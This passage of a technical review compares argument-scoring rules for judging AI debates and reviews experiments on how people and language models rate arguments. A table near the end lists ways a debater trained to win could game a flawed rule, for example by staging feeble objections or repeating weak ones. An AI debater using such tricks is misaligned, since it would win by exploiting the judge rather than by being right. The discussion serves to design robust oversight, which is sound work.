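
They use δ in two rules. Modified quadratic energy applies the original influence function to δ. The other rule is named after the double rectified linear unit, a function that limits values to the range −1 to 1. Its formula simplifies to τ + γ · δ / 2, limited to the range 0 to 1, where the user chooses γ to set how much the replies count relative to the base score. The table gives a claim's score when every base score is 1 and γ is 1.

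| Attackers, supporters | Quadratic energy | Modified, sum | Modified, max | Double linear, sum | Double linear, max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 7, 5 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 12, 10 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 102, 100 | 0.20 | 0.9996 | 0.9985 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

CRC, published two years earlier, gives the same scores as the sum version of the double linear rule in all five debates. DF-QuAD gives 0 in the first debate and 1 in the others.

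Alfano and colleagues prove that both of their rules are open-minded, but their list of principles omits resilience, which the double linear rule violates. Under that rule, at γ = 1, one attacker of strength 1 lowers a claim from 0.5 to 0. Dividing by volume also does not protect against repetition when only one side has replied. Five attackers of strength 0.3 lower a claim from 0.5 to 0 under the double linear rule, and to 0.15 under both modified quadratic energy and the original quadratic energy rule.

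A further comparison of the rules used 600 generated graphs with random base scores, in which the attackers' total exceeded the supporters' by about 2 while the number of supporters ranged from 1 to 1,000. As the number of supporters grew, the claim's average distance from its base score stayed flat under quadratic energy, the Euler-based rule and the MLP-based rule, but shrank under DF-QuAD and the new rules. These results confirm that the formulas behave as designed. They are not evidence that a verdict should return to the base score, because the generated graphs had no correct verdicts to compare against.

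Dividing by volume also changes rankings, because a larger difference between support and attack can give a smaller δ. Suppose one claim has total support of 10 and total attack of 9, and another has support of 0.5 and no attack. The difference is 1 for the first claim and 0.5 for the second, but the first claim's δ is only 1/19 in the sum version and 1/10 in the max version, while the second claim's δ is 0.5 in both. If both claims start at 0.5, quadratic energy gives the first a score of 0.75 and the second 0.60. The sum version of modified quadratic energy gives the first 0.501 and the second 0.60. Monotonicity allows either ranking, because the first claim has both more support and more attack.

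### Does only the difference count?

Bayes' theorem can be used to defend the rules that add strengths. Suppose each reply is an independent observation that favours the true side with a known probability p. A reply for the claim multiplies its odds by p/(1 − p), and a reply against it divides them by the same number. A hundred supporters then cancel a hundred attackers exactly, so 102 attackers and 100 supporters give the same evidence as two attackers alone. The MLP-based rule performs this calculation if each reply's strength is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If every reply has a strength of 1, which corresponds to p of about 73%, a claim that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.12 in both debates.

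The defence assumes that we know p. If p were 73%, we would expect 202 replies to split about 148 to 54, and a split of 102 to 100 would be more than seven standard deviations away. Such a split would suggest that the replies are much less reliable than their strengths imply, or that they are not independent. Suppose instead that we start by treating every value of p between 50% and 100% as equally likely. Two attackers and no supporters then move a claim from even odds to 7 to 1 against, while 102 attackers and 100 supporters move it only to about 1.25 to 1 against. The number of replies matters in this case because a nearly even split among many replies is evidence that the individual replies are unreliable.

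This would favour dividing by volume when a language model supplies the strengths and nobody has checked them against outcomes. But the argument holds only if the number of replies on each side reflects the evidence. In a debate that gives both sides the same number of turns, the replies split evenly whether or not they are reliable.

Suppose a claim with base score 0.5 has five independent attackers of strength 0.9 and five independent supporters of strength 0.7. Quadratic energy lowers the claim's score to 0.25. The sum version of modified quadratic energy lowers it only to 0.49, so the verdict barely changes even though every attacker is stronger than every supporter.

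## Whether people and language models judge as the principles require

The arguments for the principles come from proofs, invented debates, and what a few researchers find reasonable. Several experiments test whether other people rate arguments the same way, and one tests whether language models do.

### Ninety-eight students, with and without a diagram

*Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022) tested four principles on 98 master's students in Belgrade with no background in computer science or argumentation theory. (The abstract gives 96, which is probably the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests.) After a short tutorial and three control questions, each student did 16 tasks. In each task, the student rated two to four short arguments from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong). One group of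 57 saw a diagram of the attacks next to the text, and the other 41 saw only the text.

| Principle | What a student had to do | Text only | With diagram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | keep the same ranking when unrelated arguments join the debate | 73.1% | 88.8% |
| Anonymity within a task | give equal ratings to arguments in symmetrical positions | 71.5% | 91.4% |
| Void precedence | rate every unattacked argument above every attacked one | 47.3% | 73.0% |
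| Maximality | give every unattacked argument a 4 | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| Anonymity between tasks | give matching rankings to two debates with the same graph but different content | 24.9% | 63.5% |

The low figures at the bottom are weak evidence about the principles for graphs with base scores. These tasks had no base scores, which is equivalent to setting them all to 1, so maximality required the top rating for every unattacked argument. In one task, a tennis player says that the players' association should give young players more money because sponsors have too much influence. Nothing attacks this argument, but a student may still disagree with it. Only 12% of the text group and 21% of the diagram group gave a 4 to both unattacked arguments in that task. Vesic and colleagues suspect that maximality is too strong. Stability, its counterpart for graphs with base scores, allows a student to start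 the argument at 3 and leave it there.

Anonymity between tasks has the same problem. In one debate, two historians disagree about the nationality of a painter's only wife, and both contradict Roger, who says the painter had several wives. In another, two detectives disagree about a murder weapon, and both contradict the suspect's son, who says she is innocent. The graphs match, but a student may trust historians and detectives to different degrees. Anonymity as defined for graphs with base scores permits this, because it applies only when corresponding arguments have the same base score. Void precedence fails once base scores differ. Under DF-QuAD, an argument that starts at 0.9 and has an attacker of strength 0.1 ends at 0.81, above an unattacked argument at 0.5.

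Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, had already questioned whether people's opinions can be represented with only attacks and three statuses (accepted, rejected and undecided). They used experimental data to argue for models with supports and degrees of belief. Vesic and colleagues quote Polberg and Hunter's observation that participants drew on personal knowledge, which would explain why maximality and anonymity failed. These findings favour debate graphs with supports and base scores over Dung's graphs, but not any particular scoring rule.

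The independence test is the cleanest because each student rates the same arguments twice. In one pair of tasks, two witnesses disagree about the colour of Lady Gaga's dress, and the second task adds two remarks about an award nomination. In three of the five pairs, the original arguments were symmetrical, so a student could comply just by rating them equal both times, and at least 90% of each group did. In the other two pairs, the original debate contained an unattacked argument, and compliance was 54% and 39% with text only, and 74% and 83% with the diagram. No pair repeated a debate unchanged, so some of these failures may just be inconsistent rating.

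The diagram helped on all 44 items, significantly on 27. It may have helped students see which arguments conflicted, but they may also have inferred from it what the experimenters wanted, because two diagrams of the same shape suggest the same answer whatever the text says. A later study, *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026), again found that diagrams helped, but not on the principles it added, which included simple reinstatement. When people were given no diagram, drawing the graph themselves improved their compliance, and a brief tutorial improved it on several principles.

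### Whether a defender helps

When C attacks B and B attacks A, simple reinstatement requires A to end up stronger than B, and C to be at least as strong as A. Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, tested this online with 1,048 people from the UK and the US. Each person rated one chain from 1 to 5. In the neutral version, A says that it won't rain today, B points to the clouds and says it will, and C replies that these are cumulus clouds, which do not produce rain. In the other version, which used the common preference for natural products, B recommends natural water as healthier than water made in a laboratory, and C replies that the two are chemically identical.

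In each group, only 10.3% to 16.5% of people complied with simple reinstatement, while 44.4% to 69.8% complied with void precedence. The diagram made no significant difference to either. Petrović and colleagues suggest that this is because their participants, unlike the students in Belgrade, had no tutorial. People who saw the version about natural water had 71% lower odds of following void precedence, mainly because they rated C lower. A technical error made the group sizes range from 116 to 400, and each person saw only one example.

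The average ratings in the neutral version without a diagram were 4.14 for C, 3.16 for B and 2.30 for A. Petrović and colleagues point out that A is a bare claim while B gives a reason, so the two probably had different base scores, in which case this order need not violate any of the principles. If we map the five-point scale evenly onto 0 to 1, the averages become 0.79, 0.54 and 0.33, and quadratic energy reproduces them from base scores of 0.79 for C, 0.87 for B and 0.42 for A.

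DF-QuAD cannot reproduce them. With an attacker at 0.785, B's strength can be at most 0.215, or 1.9 on the five-point scale. This could mean that an attack weakens an argument less in people's judgment than in DF-QuAD. But participants were asked only how strong each argument was, and some may have rated the quality of B's reasoning without taking C into account, which is closer to reporting a base score.

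Ratings taken before and after each reply would distinguish the two. Petrović and colleagues plan to introduce arguments step by step, as Rahwan and colleagues did in 2010. In the 2010 experiment, people rated the first argument higher when it appeared alone than when both its attacker and its defender were present. The defender therefore restored the argument's rating only partly, as it does under the categoriser.

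People's judgments come closer to the older theory in some settings. Cramer and Guillaume (2019) gave participants twelve graphs of three to eight arguments, each presented as both text and a diagram and set in the same fictional scenario. Grounded semantics and CF2, an extension semantics that treats loops differently, predicted the answers best. Some participants used a simpler strategy that grounded semantics predicted very well. A fictional scenario leaves less room for personal knowledge, which may be why people followed the graph more closely in this study.

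### Language models against QuAD

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* tests whether language models rank arguments as the scoring rule QuAD would. It uses the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, with 39, 33 and 11 arguments, and 19 online debates that averaged 13 arguments each. Annotators had already marked the attacks and supports between the arguments. The researchers gave every argument a base score of 0.5 and ranked the arguments with QuAD. They then removed the annotated links, numbered the arguments in their original order, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B to rank them by logical strength and by the attacks and supports between them. Much stronger models have since been released.

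The main measure was Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With a plain request, average agreement with QuAD was 0.11 on both collections. With three worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, it rose to 0.46 on the online debates and 0.35 on the play. Agreement was lower on longer debates, at 0.33 and 0.28 for the play's two long acts and 0.43 for the short one. The larger of the three Llama models agreed with QuAD more. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, matched the best of the four other models on the play but did worse than all of them on the online debates.

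Low agreement does not show that the models judged badly. The paper prints one full debate, on whether random sobriety tests deter drunk driving. The table adds the scores under quadratic energy, also with base scores of 0.5.

| Argument | Link | QuAD | Quadratic energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Random tests deter drunk driving. | none (this is the claim) | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 2. A safety council's review found that a higher perceived risk of detection matters. | supports 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
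| 3. Many countries with random tests have seen no real fall. | attacks 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4. There is little evidence of deterrence. | supports 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5. Checkpoints cut alcohol-related crashes by 20%. | supports 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 6. Repeat offenders do not respond to deterrence. | attacks 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7. Random tests work better than the alternatives. | supports 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
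| 8. Police catch most drunk drivers in other ways. | attacks 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

QuAD ranks the claim sixth of the eight arguments, while quadratic energy and the MLP-based and Euler-based rules all rank it first. The correlation between the QuAD and quadratic energy rankings is only 0.59, so a model that followed quadratic energy perfectly would look mediocre on this test.

Ties also lower the highest possible agreement. QuAD gives 0.5 to all four unanswered arguments, but the models had to rank the arguments without ties. With the usual treatment of ties, the highest possible ρ on this debate is 0.93. For a debate with only a claim and twelve unanswered replies, it would be 0.46.

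The uniform base scores also penalise a judge for taking evidence into account. The request mentions logical strength, so a model has good reason to rank the safety council's review above an unsupported opinion, but QuAD treats them as equal. The paper defends its choice of QuAD partly by citing Vesic and colleagues as evidence that QuAD's principles match human judgment. But their experiment had no supports or base scores, and QuAD does not satisfy two of its four principles, void precedence and maximality, in this setting.

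### Shuffling the arguments

Sensitivity to order is a more serious fault than disagreement with QuAD. A debate graph does not record the order in which arguments appear, so every scoring rule gives the same strengths to two transcripts with the same arguments, links and base scores. Here each argument was labelled by its position, so shuffling the arguments renames them, and a judge whose ranking then changes violates anonymity.

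The researchers shuffled each debate into five orders consistent with the direction of its links, and tested Llama 3 70B on the results. Agreement with QuAD fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of collection and prompt. With worked examples and reasoning, it fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. If order had no effect, agreement would have varied only randomly between runs. That variation is not negligible, with a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.19 across the five orders, but a fall in nearly every combination is hard to attribute to chance.

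The size of the fall does not measure how much the model's ranking changed, because two very different rankings can agree with QuAD equally well. Measuring that change would require comparing the model's rankings with each other and with those from repeated runs on a single order.

The shuffling may also have changed the graph the model inferred, because the transcript did not mark the links and a reply was harder to interpret when it no longer followed its target. Even in the original order, the models were unreliable at recovering the links. Their best average F1 scores, which combine how many links they found with how many of their answers were right (1 is perfect), were 0.71 on the online debates and 0.59 on the play. Giving the model the links would show whether it infers the wrong graph but weighs it consistently, or infers the right graph but favours late arguments.

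### Base scores from a language model

A scoring rule avoids this problem because it ignores order by construction, but it needs base scores, which may also come from a language model. The usual method is to ask the model for a number between 0 and 1. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* objects that this method gives nearly every argument the same rating. In its example debate about a carbon tax, all seven arguments got 0.8 or 0.9. When base scores barely differ, the verdict depends almost entirely on the shape of the graph, and a good objection counts for little more than a poor one.

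The paper's alternative adjusts each rating by how predictable the argument's wording is. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the text before it, and μ is the average logarithm of these probabilities over the argument:

```
m = (μ − lowest μ in the debate) / (highest μ − lowest μ)

base score = prompted rating · (1 + m − average m),  limited to 0–1
```

The researchers tried this with the model Qwen2.5 7B on ten debates they created, each with about ten arguments. The average base score hardly changed, from 0.76 to 0.74, but the standard deviation rose from 0.11 to 0.25. They consider the new distribution more meaningful, but they did not compare either set of scores with human ratings or known answers, and a wider spread is not evidence of accuracy. Predictable wording is also a doubtful sign of a good argument, because a cliché is easy to predict, and so probably is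 a restatement of an earlier point, while an original objection may not be.

The adjustment also violates independence, because it compares each argument with the most and least predictable ones in the whole debate. Suppose three arguments all have a prompted rating of 0.6, with μ at −2, −3 and −4. Their base scores become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If someone then adds an unrelated remark about vaccines, also rated 0.6 but with very unexpected wording (μ = −8), the first three base scores change to 0.83, 0.73 and 0.63. If the third argument attacks the first and there are no other links, adding the remark lowers the first argument's strength from 0.63 to 0.31 under DF-QuAD.

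The two methods can disagree by more than the scoring rules do. In the carbon tax debate, the argument that we cannot ignore the immediate economic reality had a prompted rating of 0.9 and an adjusted rating of 0.4. If the attacker in the employment debate dropped from 0.9 to 0.4, DF-QuAD would give the claim 0.44 instead of 0.19. That change of 0.25 is slightly larger than the gap between the lowest and highest scores from the four rules on the original debate.

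Errors in the links can do more damage than errors in base scores, because they turn an attack into a support. The paper also compares two ways of classifying the links across the ten debates. Prompting labelled 33% of the possible pairs as attacks and 46% as supports, while the method based on the model's probabilities labelled 46% as attacks and 35% as supports. In the carbon tax debate, prompting recorded the conservative speaker's appeal to economic reality as support for the claim he was opposing, a mistake that testing a scoring rule against the principles cannot reveal.

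### What compliance can show

The principles are standards for how strength should behave, whereas these experiments measure what judges actually do. Vesic describes principles as conditions that a system should satisfy, but lists "How intuitive are our models?" among the field's open problems.

Human judgments deserve attention for three reasons. Researchers usually defend a principle with an example they expect readers to find obvious, such as the restaurant tip or the Fields medallist, and that defence fails if most people judge the example differently. Human judgments can also show that a graph leaves something out, as the failures of maximality showed for base scores. Finally, if a scoring rule is meant to replace the human judge in Irving and colleagues' protocol, a large disagreement between the rule and careful human judges needs an explanation.

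The case against making a scoring rule follow people's judgments is that people make mistakes, and one purpose of the rule is to avoid them. The preference for natural products made people less willing to accept a sound point about chemistry, but that does not justify building the preference into a rule. The effects of diagrams and tutorials do not settle the matter, because these aids may have helped people apply standards they already held or taught them the experimenters' standards. Agreement between people and language models adds little evidence, because the models learned from human writing and may share the same biases.

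How much the evidence matters depends on the reason for the principle. We want a debate verdict to satisfy independence because otherwise a debater could gain by adding irrelevant remarks. That reason holds however many people such remarks sway, and it gets stronger the more people they sway. But no proof determines how many weak objections should equal a strong one, so careful human judgments on arguments known to be independent would be useful evidence for choosing that number. Neither Vesic and colleagues nor Petrović and colleagues tested how people make this tradeoff, and they did not test balance or monotonicity either.

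## Choosing and testing a rule for AI debate verdicts

Choosing a scoring rule for debates requires deciding what the base scores mean, which principles are compulsory, which optional principles suit the kind of debate, which aggregation and influence functions to use, and which tests the finished system must pass. Published advice covers only part of this. Amgoud and colleagues offer their principles to help people choose a rule, and say that the need for resilience depends on the application. Cavatorta and Rago require balance, monotonicity and duality of any rule that ranks peace agreements, and strict monotonicity once they combine the views of two citizens. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, ask that a person's correction to an argument's rating never move the verdict the wrong way. None of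 these papers is about debaters trained to win. Recommendations below without a cited source are inferences from the formulas and from what such a debater could exploit.

### What the numbers stand for

A reply's base score should have one meaning. In ArgLLM, built by Freedman and colleagues, the model gives each argument a single percentage for both whether it is correct and how well it supports or refutes its target. A true but irrelevant remark can therefore get the same rating as a relevant but doubtful one. Qnt-Arg, the debate system in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, scores the two separately, using correctness as the base score and the strength of support or refutation as the weight of the link. Replacing these with one joint rating lowered its accuracy on six debate datasets from 78.4% to 76.7%.

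For a debate verdict, the base score of a reply should be the probability that the reply is correct, judged before anyone answers it. The link weight should represent the reply's importance, so that the other side can dispute its importance separately from its correctness.

The claim's base score must be chosen separately. Starting every claim at 0.5 lowered Qnt-Arg's accuracy to 74.8%. Freedman and colleagues found that, with one attacker and one supporter per claim, starting from the model's own estimate of the claim did better than starting from 0.5 in 21 of 22 combinations of model and dataset. In their example about whether Spain once banned Kepler's works, a supporter of 0.85 and an attacker of 0.70 give the claim a strength of 0.75. DF-QuAD would give 0.575 if the claim started at 0.5, so the model's initial estimate must have been about 0.71, and it accounts for most of the margin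 above 0.5.

That is a good reason to use the estimate when the aim is accuracy on questions the model can mostly answer, but not when people hold a debate because they do not trust the model's opinion. A supervisor can compute the verdict from both starting points and send the debate to a person if the winner changes.

The threshold also needs a rule for ties. ArgLLM classifies a claim as true only if its strength is above 0.5, whereas Qnt-Arg and *MArgE* also accept a strength of exactly 0.5. If a claim starts at 0.5 and has one attacker and one supporter, each with strength 0.8, every balanced rule leaves it at 0.5, so ArgLLM would classify it as false and *MArgE* as true. Language models tend to produce round numbers, so such ties will not be rare. Whoever sets the threshold should settle ties by whether accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one does more harm.

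### What a debater gains when a principle fails

A debate verdict must satisfy a principle if violating the principle would give a debater a way to win that doesn't depend on being right.

| Principle | What a debater could do if it failed |
| --- | --- |
| Anonymity | win by speaking in a favourable position, such as last |
| Independence | change the verdict with a remark on another topic |
| Directionality | strengthen an argument by aiming it at a convenient target |
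| Stability | get more than the evaluator's rating for an argument that nobody has answered |
| Neutrality | keep doing damage with an objection that the other side has completely refuted |
| Equivalence | stage a feeble objection to one's own argument, refute it, and collect a bonus for surviving |
| Balance | raise a claim by attracting more attack than support |
| Monotonicity | raise a claim by strengthening the objections to it |
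| Weakening and strengthening | get one supporter rated 1, after which no number of attacks can take the claim below its base score |

Cavatorta and Rago defend balance on different grounds. They say it would be inconsistent for an agreement that faces stronger opposition than support to score above its base score. This argument concerns how to interpret the output, so someone who only wanted a rough ranking might ignore it. The exploit is harder to ignore because debaters would learn to use it during training.

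Equivalence is the only entry that needs an exception. Discounting overlapping objections protects against repetition but necessarily violates equivalence. The exception should cover only overlap, since a bonus for arguments that have survived an attack would encourage the staged objections in the table.

All seven rules described earlier satisfy every row except the last, which three of them fail in some cases. DF-QuAD fails it when strengths reach 1, and the Euler-based and MLP-based rules fail it when the claim's base score is 0 or 1. The compulsory principles therefore eliminate few established rules. They are more useful for finding errors in a home-made formula or an implementation.

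### A proof with one flaw, and a weighing of evidence

A single real flaw settles a debate about whether a proof is valid, but no single trial settles one about whether a drug shortens flu. The case for the four optional principles therefore seems to differ between the two debates.

**Compensation.** In the proof debate, many weak objections can together make the proof unlikely to be correct, which is a reason to allow compensation. Suppose ten objections each challenge a different step, and each has an independent 20% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so the proof is probably wrong even though no single objection is convincing. A rule based only on the strongest objection would miss this. A hundred complaints about notation should still not outweigh one false step, so they should get strengths near 0, because they would not invalidate the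 proof even if they were correct.

In the drug debate, evidence should accumulate across independent trials, but not across trials that share a faulty thermometer. This is a reason to merge duplicates before scoring, not to reject compensation. Both debates need compensation, though they differ in how many weak arguments should equal one strong one. DF-QuAD's product gives the 89% exactly. A sum is better for independent evidence, because log-odds add.

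**Resilience.** Amgoud and colleagues motivate resilience with debates on societal issues, which lack formal rules by which one argument could reduce another's strength to 0. Mathematics has such rules, so it is reasonable to want a proof's strength to fall to 0 once someone gives a counterexample to a step. But then one mistaken rating of 1 would decide the debate. With base scores capped at 0.99, DF-QuAD is resilient and can still lower the proof to a hundredth of its base score, which is low enough for any decision. In the drug debate, there is little reason to let one trial reduce a claim to 0.

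**Duality.** Duality is desirable in the drug debate, which should give the same answer whether the question is "does it work?" or "does it fail to work?" If one kind of error is worse than the other, the threshold can account for that. Duality is less clearly desirable in the proof debate. Suppose a proof starts at 0.9, one objection of strength 0.9 identifies a flaw, and one supporting argument of strength 0.9 is that a colleague read the proof and found nothing wrong. DF-QuAD cancels the two and leaves the proof at 0.9, which seems to be a reason not to treat attack and support alike.

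Dropping duality would not help, since balance also requires an equally strong attacker and supporter to cancel. The problem is how the graph represents defences of the proof. A general report that the proof looked fine does not answer the objection, but it is a reason to raise the proof's base score. A check of the disputed step does answer the objection, so it should attack it. If all defences take one of these two forms, the proof has only attackers, and DF-QuAD multiplies its base score by 1 minus the strength of each. An unanswered flaw of strength 0.9 then lowers the proof from 0.9 to 0.09. Cavatorta and Rago require duality because endorsing and not endorsing a clause are exact opposites in their model, but finding a flaw and failing to find one are not.

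**Strict monotonicity** matters less for a proof than for the drug debate. Once one flaw has reduced a proof's strength to almost nothing, a second flaw makes little difference. The second should still lower the proof's strength if somebody rebuts the first, and under DF-QuAD it does. In the drug debate, a side that has one trial of strength 1 could gain nothing from further trials if the rule violates the principle, as DF-QuAD does. But strict monotonicity also makes every extra objection help the side that raises it, so the protocol has to limit the number of replies and someone has to merge the restatements.

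For a proof, these considerations favour DF-QuAD on a graph where the claim has attackers but no direct supporters. For evidence, they favour a rule that adds strengths. Both pairings follow from probability arithmetic and are not published recommendations.

In *A Methodology for Incompleteness-Tolerant and Modular Gradual Semantics for Argumentative Statement Graphs*, Rago, Vasileiou and colleagues describe another way of handling a proof. Their method applies an ordinary scoring rule to each premise of an argument separately, then combines the results into a strength for the whole argument. If it multiplies them, a proof with ten steps at 0.99 each has a strength of about 0.90, and an objection that lowers one step to 0.05 lowers the whole proof to about 0.05. A debater must then say which step an objection is about, which is useful for a judge to know anyway.

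### The seven rules against the principles

The table assumes graphs without loops. "Inside" means a rule satisfies the principle if every base score lies strictly between 0 and 1. Strict monotonicity allows ties at 0 and 1. The h-categoriser, max-based and card-based columns cover only graphs that have attacks and no supports. For these rules, "weakening and strengthening" therefore means only weakening, open-mindedness means that enough attackers bring the score close to 0, and duality does not apply.

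| Principle | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Euler-based | MLP-based | h-categoriser (attacks only) | Max-based (attacks only) | Card-based (attacks only) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymity, independence, directionality, equivalence | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stability, neutrality | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Balance, monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
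| Weakening and strengthening | inside | yes | inside | inside | yes | yes | yes |
| Strict monotonicity | inside | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Duality | yes | yes | no | yes | – | – | – |
| Resilience | inside | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Open-mindedness | no | yes | no | inside | yes | no | yes |
| Compensation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Quadratic energy has no exceptions in the table, which makes it a sensible default for a debate with support on both sides, but its scores have no natural reading as probabilities. The MLP-based rule's scores do, but its link weights need to be chosen carefully. At a weight of 1, no reply can multiply or divide the odds of its target by more than e, about 2.7, so a rebuttal of strength 0.9 lowers an objection only from 0.8 to 0.62. For a certainly correct rebuttal to divide the odds by 20, the weight must be ln 20, or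 about 3. At that weight, the 0.9 rebuttal lowers the objection to 0.21.

The Euler-based rule is a poor choice for either kind of debate. It violates duality, and its floor makes rebuttals too weak.

### One debate, two winners

Two systems disagree about whether a team should run a database migration tonight.

| Argument | Content | Link | Base score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c | The migration is safe to run tonight. | none (this is the claim) | 0.5 |
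| s | It ran without errors on a full copy of the data. | supports c | 0.7 |
| a | It will lock the orders table for an hour. | attacks c | 0.8 |
| r | It works in small batches that lock the table for under a second. | attacks a | 0.9 |
| w₁–w₄ | The engineer on call is new; the disk is rather full; the live server runs a slightly newer version; the backup log has a warning. | each attacks c | 0.2 each |

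Each rule first lowers a because of r, then sets the five attackers of c against s.

| Rule | Strength of a | Combined attack on c | Support for c | Strength of c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DF-QuAD | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.44 | 1.24 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Euler-based | 0.73 | 1.53 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| MLP-based | 0.62 | 1.42 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

With a threshold of one half, the migration goes ahead under DF-QuAD but not under the other three semantics. A small change to the debate shows why the results differ.

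| Version of the debate | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Euler-based | MLP-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| as recorded | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| a has strength 0 | 0.55 | 0.495 | 0.48 | 0.475 |
| without w₁–w₄ | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.495 | 0.52 |
| w₁–w₄ merged into one attacker of 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.502 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Even a perfect rebuttal would not save the claim under the rules that add, because the four small worries sum to 0.8 and the support is only 0.7. DF-QuAD combines the same four into 0.59 and would need six to outweigh the supporter. The rules therefore split over compensation, or more exactly over how many weak arguments each needs to offset a strong one. The verdict also depends on how much a rebuttal can weaken its target. If DF-QuAD kept its product but used quadratic energy's influence function, a would stay at 0.44 and the claim would end at 0.497.

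The table of principles shows none of this, because all four rules satisfy compensation. Balance sets no limit under DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and the MLP-based rule, because neither side is stronger by the pairing method. Under the Euler-based rule, argument a keeps a strength of 0.73 against the supporter's 0.70, so the attackers are stronger and balance requires the claim's strength to stay at or below 0.5. Strict monotonicity, the principle Cavatorta and Rago use to reject DF-QuAD, doesn't apply here either, because no argument has strength 1.

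The right verdict depends on what the strengths represent. Suppose that each strength is an independent chance that the objection is a good enough reason not to run the migration. The chance that none of the five holds is 0.92 × 0.8⁴, or 0.38, so the claim's strength should not exceed 0.38. DF-QuAD combines the objections into an attack of 0.62, which matches this calculation, but then offsets it with the successful test run. If the test run instead raises the claim's base score from 0.5 to 0.85, the claim ends at 0.32.

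If the replies are instead pieces of evidence whose strengths measure shifts in log-odds, and the worries are independent, then the MLP-based score of 0.33 is right. The claim could still deserve to win if the four worries were really one and the rebuttal were stronger than a weight of 1 can represent. With the worries merged and a weight of 3 on the rebuttal, the claim scores 0.57. As the debate stands, neither reading of the replies supports DF-QuAD's verdict.

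### Test graphs

An auditor should run a few small graphs through the actual program, because published formulas contain misprints and implementations introduce further errors. Each row below gives one result that the principle requires and one known failure.

| Principle | Graph | Required result | Known failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stability | claim 0, no replies | 0 | the Iterative Schema accepts the claim |
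| Neutrality | claim 0.5, one attacker of 0 | 0.5 | the reprinted card-based formula gives 0.25 |
| Balance | claim 0.2, attacker 0.8, supporter 0.8 | 0.2 | QuAD gives 0.44 |
| Weakening | claim 0.5, two attackers of 1, one supporter of 1 | below 0.5 | DF-QuAD gives 0.5 |
| Strict monotonicity | claim 0.5, attacker 1, supporter 0.4; then add an attacker of 0.9 | the score falls | DF-QuAD gives 0.2 both times |
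| Duality | claim 0.6 with attacker 0.65; claim 0.4 with supporter 0.65 | the scores add up to 1 | the Euler-based scores add up to 1.04 |
| Resilience | claim 0.5, attacker 1 | above 0 | DF-QuAD gives 0 |
| Open-mindedness | claim 0.9, supporter 0.5, a hundred attackers of 1 | close to 0 | DF-QuAD gives 0.45, the Euler-based rule 0.81 |

The balance test should not use a claim that starts at 0.5, because QuAD would then pass by accident. Tests that contain strengths of 1 are worth repeating with 0.99. A rule that passes only with 0.99 may be responding by an amount too small to matter.

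Anonymity and independence need tests on the whole pipeline. Shuffling the speakers' turns, with each reply still attached to its target, should not change the verdict, nor should adding a remark on another subject. If a language model supplies the base scores, the test has to include a new set of ratings, preferably several, so that random variation is not mistaken for a violation.

Compensation doesn't require one particular result, so the designer has to state how many weak objections equal a strong one, such as three of strength 0.3 for one of 0.9, and check that the program follows this rule. Copying one weak objection five times then shows how much a debater can gain by repeating it.

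It also helps to delete arguments from real debates one at a time and see whether the winner changes. In one debate about performance-enhancing drugs in sport, Qnt-Arg gave the winning side's claim a score of 0.526. When the links from two rebuttals were removed, the score fell to 0.492 and the claim lost. A verdict that changes this easily deserves review by a person, however many principles the rule satisfies.

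### Systems that compute verdicts this way

Most current systems follow ArgLLM's design. A language model writes one argument for a claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes one for and one against each of those arguments. The model rates the arguments, DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength, and a threshold of 0.5 converts that strength into a verdict of true or false. Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLM on three sets of 500 claims about common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medicine. With the model's own estimate as the claim's base score and one argument on each side, ArgLLM was more accurate than asking the model directly in 8 of the 22 combinations, equal in 4 and less accurate in 10. GPT-4o, the largest model, scored 83% on the medical claims with ArgLLM and 85% when asked directly.

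These results provide little evidence about DF-QuAD. When a claim starts at 0.5 and has one unanswered attacker and one unanswered supporter, weakening and strengthening already guarantee that the side with the higher rating wins. Any rule that satisfies both principles would have produced the same true-or-false answers. Differences between rules begin to show when a side has several replies, when replies have their own replies, or when a claim starts away from the threshold.

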